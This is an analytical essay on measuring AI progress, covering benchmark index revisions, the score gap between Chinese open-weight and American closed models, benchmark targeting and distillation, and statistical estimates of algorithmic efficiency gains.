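A harder test can increase the gap between two models even if neither has targeted anything. CritPt v2 has 70 physics questions, but the index uses only 40. Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and K3.1 Pro 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models would also have solved the 30 easy questions, their scores on the full test would be:

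GPT-6 Astra: (0.72 × 40 + 30) / 70 = 84%

K3.1 Pro: (0.45 × 40 + 30) / 70 ≈ 69%

The gap would then be only 15 points, with no change in what either model can do. Tests that have become too easy hide differences in the same way. The 3-point gap on the old index may therefore have understated K3.1 Pro's distance from the frontier. The 12-point gap comes from a test that is more sensitive to differences between strong models, so it is not a more exact measurement of the same quantity.

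Scores from different versions of the index are hard to compare for the same reason. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the gap at 6 points in April, when Kimi K2.6 had 54 and GPT-5.5 had 60. K3 scored 57 at its release in July, but a later page lists it at 44. Some of the movement in these figures came from changes to the index, so they don't show that open models gained on the frontier and then collapsed.

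### A private test on which Kimi did well

Kimi K3's result on AA-Briefcase in July is good evidence against the idea that Chinese models owe their scores to public questions. In this test, models work on realistic office projects with thousands of files and produce documents such as spreadsheets and presentations. All of the scored tasks are private. Artificial Analysis gave K3 an Elo rating of 1543, compared with 1574 for Claude Fable 5 and 1501 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the usual formula, Fable's 31-point lead means that it would win only about 54% of direct comparisons with K3. The previous model, Kimi K2.6, was rated 816.

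K3 came close to Fable 5 in the quality of its finished work but was much slower. It averaged 56 minutes per task, about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5, and took 83 turns compared with Fable 5's 67. Its presentation was also weaker than that of some lower-ranked models.

Private tests keep a developer from memorizing answers, but not from practicing similar tasks. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample dataset for AA-Briefcase, which a developer could use for practice. Testers who use a developer's service also send their questions to its servers, where the developer could in principle keep them. This is true of closed models too, but testers can avoid it with an open-weight model by running the model themselves.

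### The wider gap since October

By early December, K3.1 Pro had dropped to twelfth place. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a Chinese commentary on the American lead, gives it 47 points on a slightly updated version of the index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had models in the top ten. The gap of 18 points has three parts:

- 3 points already existed on the old index.
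- 9 points appeared when Artificial Analysis changed the tests.
- 6 points came afterwards, mostly because the American companies released better models.

The new tests also caused part of the fall in rank. At least six models were already ahead of K3.1 Pro on 27 October, so newer releases account for at most five of the eight places it lost.

The last 6 points are weak evidence of a lasting change. Cloutier and colleagues say the gap moves in cycles, in which a closed laboratory jumps ahead and the others then catch up. K3.1 Pro was still the highest-ranked Chinese model six weeks after its release, and a new model from Moonshot or DeepSeek could close some of the gap again.

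祁 suspects that something deeper has changed, and points to American export controls on chips, the measures OpenAI and Anthropic have taken against distillation, and the use of AI in the leaders' research. 祁 cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, probably largely because Anthropic uses AI so heavily in its research. But 祁 also says there is not yet enough evidence of a structural gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also names export controls and the crackdown on distillation, and says the lag may be as long as nine months.

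Reduced access to teacher models could matter for the next generation of Chinese models, but it has hardly had time to affect the current scores. The gap has grown since October because new American models came out, and they would have widened it whether or not Moonshot could still use Claude. Lambert does not expect changes in distillation to decide the balance between open and closed models. A better way to check 祁's explanation would be to compare the next flagship models from Moonshot and DeepSeek with closed models released at the same time, using tests new to both.

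A model can have a short lag in months and a large gap in points, because when closed models improve quickly, it can be many points behind today's best and still match one from three months ago. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) links the 93-day figure for K3.1 Pro to the Progress Index, a separate scale on which Artificial Analysis tracks capability over time. The lag in months is more useful for judging a recipe if it identifies the closed model that the follower has matched, because the recipe might be evidence of what that model cost.

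### Closed laboratories target tests too

Targeting biases a comparison only to the extent that one side does more of it. Closed laboratories also publish benchmark scores to attract customers, and they are the first to pay for new training environments. Lambert's example of a model whose scores overstate its usefulness is Google's Gemini 3, a closed model that had excellent results but played almost no part in the agent work where companies were using AI tools. Gemini 4 Argon also lost points in the October revision. It scored 25.7% on the private FrontierCode test, almost the same as K3.1 Pro, so weak results on that test are not limited to Chinese or open models.

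Lambert thinks that Chinese laboratories focus on benchmarks slightly more than comparable American ones, because they need to show investors and users that they are keeping up. He also calls it naive to attribute their success to overfitting, which means training a model so closely to a test that the gains don't carry over elsewhere. Open models do very badly on a few unusual tests, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but unexpectedly well on many others that nobody is likely to have targeted. This is an experienced developer's judgment, not a measurement. If he is right, the difference in targeting is real but fairly small.

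Measuring the difference requires two versions of one test, equally difficult, one public and one private. The bias in the public comparison is then:

bias = (open model's public score − its private score) − (closed model's public score − its private score)

Suppose an open model scores 70% on the public version of a benchmark and 60% on the private one, and a closed model scores 75% and 70%. Both have gained from the public questions, the open model by 10 points and the closed model by 5. The gap between them is 5 points on the public test and 10 on the private one, so the public test shows only half the difference. If both had gained 10 points, the public gap would have been correct even though both scores were too high.

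The October revision changed the difficulty and the subjects along with the share of private questions, so it does not have this design. Some individual tests in the revision come closer. For AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis adjusted the public subset in October so that models perform consistently on the public and private questions. If a later model does clearly better on the public subset, its developer has probably trained on those questions or similar ones.

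New questions can serve the same purpose for models that already exist. DeepSeek-R1 scored less than 5 points lower on the new 2025 AIME than on the 2024 exam, which had been public for about a year when R1 came out. A drop this small makes it unlikely that memorized answers raised the 2024 score much, although the exams may differ in difficulty and a single problem is worth almost 7 points. The result does not rule out that DeepSeek had concentrated on competition mathematics in general, since the new exam tests the same kind of skill.

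## Statistical estimates from databases of models

Researchers also use benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI methods improve in general, often with the release dates and compute figures in Epoch AI's database of models. Published estimates range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, partly because only some include the help that followers get.

### Scher's falling minimum

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated catch-up progress from models released between 2023 and 2025. The calculation goes as follows:

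1. Take each model's training compute from Epoch AI's database and its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten tests.
2. Choose a score, such as 30, and list all the models that reached it in order of release.
3. Keep only the models that used less compute than every earlier model on the list.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. Its slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for that score.

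Scher did this for every fifth point on the index, using only models whose compute Epoch AI rated as "confident" or "likely".

| Score | Yearly fall in compute | Models on the line | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16-fold | 7 | March 2023–August 2025 |
| 10 | 70-fold | 3 | March 2023–April 2024 |
| 15 | 11-fold | 6 | March 2023–July 2025 |
| 20 | 9-fold | 8 | March 2023–July 2025 |
| 25 | 210-fold | 7 | July 2024–July 2025 |
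| 30 | 17-fold | 5 | December 2024–September 2025 |
| 35 | 26-fold | 5 | January–September 2025 |
| 40 | 16-fold | 6 | January–September 2025 |
| 45 | 30,000-fold | 6 | February–September 2025 |
| 50 | 2-fold | 2 | August–September 2025 |
| 55 | 11-fold | 2 | August–September 2025 |
| 60 | 6-fold | 2 | August–September 2025 |

The median slope is 16 times a year. Scher also calculated an average that gives more weight to the better-documented levels and none to the last three, and got 57 times a year. Leaving out just the 45-point level would lower that average to about 25.

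Fitting a line to the minimum also makes the method sensitive to errors. If the database lists far too little compute for one model, that model sets the trend, whereas a figure that is far too high usually has no effect. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of about 200 times a year because of a few such models, including two whose compute estimates Scher later judged to be wrong.

As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and scored higher. Training compute therefore fell 11-fold, a rate of about 46-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers. It wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, and by Scher's estimate cost about 11 times as much to run on them ($38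 instead of $3.40). The higher running cost therefore offsets some of the saving in training. Qwen3-30B-A3B was probably also distilled from a larger model, since Alibaba distilled its smaller Qwen3 models from its largest. Reasoning and distillation don't explain the whole reduction, because the two base models were also close in ability before any post-training.

### How one-time help becomes a yearly rate

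A teacher model or a known test helps a follower once, but a yearly rate can make that help look like rapid continuing progress. Suppose the least compute needed for some score falls tenfold in eight months, between a leader's model and a follower's. As in the earlier example, suppose that a teacher contributed a factor of 3 and targeting a factor of 1.5, which leaves 2.2 for better methods. The yearly rates are:

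apparent: 10^(12/8) ≈ 32 times

methods only: 2.2^(12/8) ≈ 3.3 times

If the same tenfold fall had taken two years, the apparent rate would have been 3.2 times a year, and the rate from methods would have been 1.5 times a year. A fixed amount of help inflates the apparent rate more over a shorter period, and all of Scher's lines for scores of 30 and above cover less than nine months. The help cancels out only if the first model on the line received as much help as the last.

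Scher's estimate therefore includes both the teacher's contribution and the effect of targeting. Scher considers it legitimate to include the teacher's contribution, since future developers will have existing models to learn from. That is a good argument when estimating how few resources today's capabilities will come to require. An estimate of what the leader needed would have to exclude the teacher's contribution.

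In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues tried to leave distilled models out of their main estimate, but they acknowledge that public information often doesn't show whether a model is distilled. The estimate also relies on only 12 Llama models to determine how capability rises with compute. In an appendix, they applied nearly the same method as Scher to scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The results ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and they considered the method unreliable.

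### Inefficient leaders and missing ones

One commenter on Scher's post objected that the result was mainly due to two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A model that wastes compute is easy to match with less, so catching up with it is weak evidence about catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16. The commenter then withdrew that claim, but not the wider complaint that the rates varied too much between levels to be reliable.

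A harder problem is that closed laboratories rarely disclose their training compute, so Scher left out models without good estimates, including OpenAI's o1. Scher acknowledged that o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and plausibly used less compute. If so, Grok 3 would not have been on the line.

This could make a large difference at the 45-point level, where the line begins with Grok 3 in February 2025 and falls about 330-fold in under seven months. If the line began instead with the full version of o1, released in December 2024, and o1 used a tenth as much compute as Grok 3, the fall would be 33-fold in about nine months, or roughly 95-fold a year instead of 30,000-fold.

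Adding o1, by contrast, would raise the estimated rate at 35 and 40 points. Those two lines begin on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, so their first model is almost certainly R1, which was itself a follower. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that o1 used ten times as much compute as R1. On that estimate, starting the 40-point line with o1 would raise its rate from 16 to about 200 times a year, mostly because of the step from o1 to R1. The commenter likewise expected that missing closed models would usually make the estimated rate too low.

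Omitting closed models therefore doesn't bias the overall rate in a known direction. But some lines include no leader, so their rate measures how quickly compute use fell among followers. Such a line cannot show how much compute the leader needed, even if every number in it is correct.

The two also disagreed about reasoning models. The commenter argued that training compute used to be a good measure of what a developer paid for a capability, but that reasoning models shift part of the cost to the computing they use when answering. Scher replied that this computing is usually cheap in absolute terms, citing language models that found working cyberattacks at about $24 each. That may be a sufficient answer for someone worried about misuse, but a company that wants a model to do ordinary office work has more reason to care about the cost of each answer.

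### The forecast for September 2026

Scher used the estimate to make a forecast, and the commenter replied with another. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Each predicted the lowest training compute of any model that would reach 65 by 29 September 2026.

| | Central estimate | 80% range | Implied fall in one year |
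|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20-fold |
| Commenter | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ | 13-fold |

Neither forecast can be settled as written, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests. In late October 2026 the best closed model scored 58 on version 4.3 of the index, lower than DeepSeek's model had scored on the old scale a year earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on version 5 in early December, but nobody would accept the compute of one of the world's strongest models as the answer. The commenter had assumed that the index would stay predictable for a year.

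Running the ten old tests on small models from 2026 whose compute is known could still settle the question. But if a model that took as much compute as Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 65, it would fall within both ranges, so the result would not separate the two views. The views were much closer than the argument had suggested, since the commenter rejected Scher's method but also thought that 3× a year was too low for catch-up progress.

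### Earlier estimates and the effect of scale

The figure of 3 times a year comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that better methods had reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000, or 2.83 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* presents this alongside two similar figures: a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3 times based on the prices of open models. The three figures measure different things, so their agreement gives the estimate less support than it seems to.

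Ho and colleagues' estimate does not account for teachers or targeting. This matters little for a history of pretraining that ends in 2023, because few of the models in it could have learned from a much stronger language model. But a history with those limits also leaves out reasoning training and most of the distillation that followers use today, so the estimate is a poor forecast of how fast they can catch up now. It may also be too high for its own period. Whitfill later argued that developers with more compute also tended to use better methods, and that correcting for this might lower the total about tenfold, which would make the rate about 2.2 times a year.

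In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They trained small language models, with at most 29 million weights, and removed one improvement at a time. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate reductions gave a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements needed only 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design.

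They then repeated the comparison at different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a high prediction error, which small runs can reach, to 29-fold at a lower one. Extending the trend to the size of typical notable models in 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) gave a factor of 352. A second improvement of this kind was a better rule for dividing compute between the number of weights and the amount of data, which DeepMind published with its Chinchilla model in 2022. The estimated total is:

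352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla rule) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The first two factors, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the gain, measured in logarithms. The largest factor is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that it is sensitive to how well they tuned the LSTMs. But they trained the compared models themselves, from scratch and without a teacher, and measured prediction error instead of scores on known tests, so their experiments remove both of the follower's advantages. The experiments provide no evidence about reinforcement learning or anything else developers introduced after 2023.

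If gains depend on scale, a single yearly rate can mislead in either direction. A follower that trains small models gains less from a new method than the leader does, so its recipe may understate how much the method helps at the frontier. The measured rate also depends on which older method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, whose efficiency appears to grow 63% a year compared with LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

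In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that AI companies avoid most of this distortion by comparing new methods with those from a few months earlier. Outsiders can't make this comparison without the companies' data.

Better data may matter more than better designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's best public recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public training text. In runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer text improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the total improvement is a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. The experiment used no teacher model during training, but a teacher may still have contributed indirectly, because developers may have used language models to select or write some of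 the newer text. The experiment also measures progress with ten well-known tests, so its results include any gains from choosing text to improve scores on those tests.

### One regression, two rates

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated several influences on performance together. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The equation is:

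log(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term covers progress shared by everyone, and the developer term covers a company's own methods. Dividing either term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a saving in compute. The term for the last of the three periods is 0.69, so shared progress since the first period reduced the compute needed by a factor of 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. Developers' own methods reduced it by a factor of up to about 61 relative to small developers. The factor is 60.5 for Microsoft and 2.3 for DeepSeek. Models from the same company also differ in efficiency, with a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

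The factor of 7.5 is fragile. The regression coefficients give very different values when the sample changes:

| Models in the regression | Number | Implied shared progress |
|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 7.5 times |
| Ten major developers | 122 | 2.2 times |
| Their smaller models | 61 | 1.7 times |
| Their larger models | 61 | 51 times |

The estimates in the second and third rows are not statistically distinguishable from no progress. The estimates probably vary partly because the largest models used more compute each year while methods also improved, which makes the two effects hard to separate in a regression.

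The contrast between the frontier and lower levels of performance is more robust. GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period, took by one estimate about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, the best of the first. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. The compute needed to reach a modest score, 15% after correction for guessing, fell about 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. Mertens and colleagues mention the 8,000-fold figure without giving the results behind it.

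The compute estimate for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, comes from a website's guess and is probably too high. Even the upper end of Epoch AI's hardware estimate, 100,000 H100 chips for 165 days, gives only about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% of peak speed. With that lower figure and the same slope, compute would explain about 2.2 points of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds between the two models, rather than more than the whole rise, and would still be by far the largest factor. Mertens and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed the models whose compute figures were guesses of this kind.

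These estimates count teacher models as part of a company's "secret sauce" and leave the teacher's own training out of their compute figures. This affects the 50-fold fall in the compute used to reach a score of 15%, which runs from Google's Flan-UL2, at 10^23.1 FLOP, to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting weights out of Nemotron-4 15B and then using the larger model as the teacher. By the rule of thumb, training the larger model on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly six times as much as Flan-UL2. A company that already has the larger model saves compute this way, but a laboratory starting from nothing would have needed more compute than Google used.

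The effect of targeting can appear in either the developer term or the remainder. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap between a company's more and less efficient models rises from 41-fold to 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues take this as a sign that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

Over the same years, the best models used far more compute while models of modest ability needed far less, so a single rate cannot describe both trends. The regression gives no sign that leading developers made savings on their largest models similar to the 50-fold or 8,000-fold fall, so it does not support treating either figure as frontier progress. However, Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because the compute such models use in answering is unknown. With those models included, the frontier depended less on scale, though compute remained the largest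 factor.

### A check from the leader's side

Since November 2026, outsiders have had a non-benchmark measure of progress at a leading laboratory. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these losses correspond to average probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

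*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The first rate is an average over years in which the loss fell by different amounts. It fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, more than the fitted line falls in three years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) points out that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

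The jump in 2026 may partly reflect a backlog. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If the decline between February and November 2026 is spread over those two years as well, it comes to about 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be an artifact of the measurement, but doubts it.

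The flat years in the loss record of OpenAI's base models may be consistent with Scher's result that methods became 16 to 60 times more efficient each year from 2023 to 2025. Gains that large might be expected to improve the base models a lot, but OpenAI could have used them to reach the same loss with less compute, or put its effort into post-training. The loss record does not include how much compute each model took, so it does not measure frontier progress as defined here, which takes into account both compute and capability.

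Post-training clearly mattered. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds Anthropic's own loss curve and likewise stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A follower that matches o3 on benchmarks has therefore matched an improvement that barely shows up in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

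Loss and benchmark scores don't speed up at the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was hardly moving. That acceleration came mainly from OpenAI's own models, as nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun in 2024. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two capability indices did not. To explain the gap, METR proposed the hypothesis in a 5 December research note that models differ in how well they turn longer answers into better ones, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

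Comparing OpenAI's loss with a follower's scores is harder still. OpenAI measured the loss on a small, private sample of its own code, and no follower has published a result on that sample. Developers also split text into tokens differently, so two models that predict the same text equally well can have different losses per token. GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

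Loss on the private sample would avoid much of the bias in benchmark scores. Followers could not have trained on the sample, which rules out most targeting by outsiders, and a base model's loss reflects little of what a teacher model contributes in post-training. OpenAI could run the base models of open-weight followers on the same code and publish their loss per byte of text, which does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens. For followers that disclose their training compute, this would show how much compute they needed to match an earlier OpenAI base model, with much less help from teachers and known tests than in any benchmark comparison. OpenAI's models would probably have some advantage from training on similar code.
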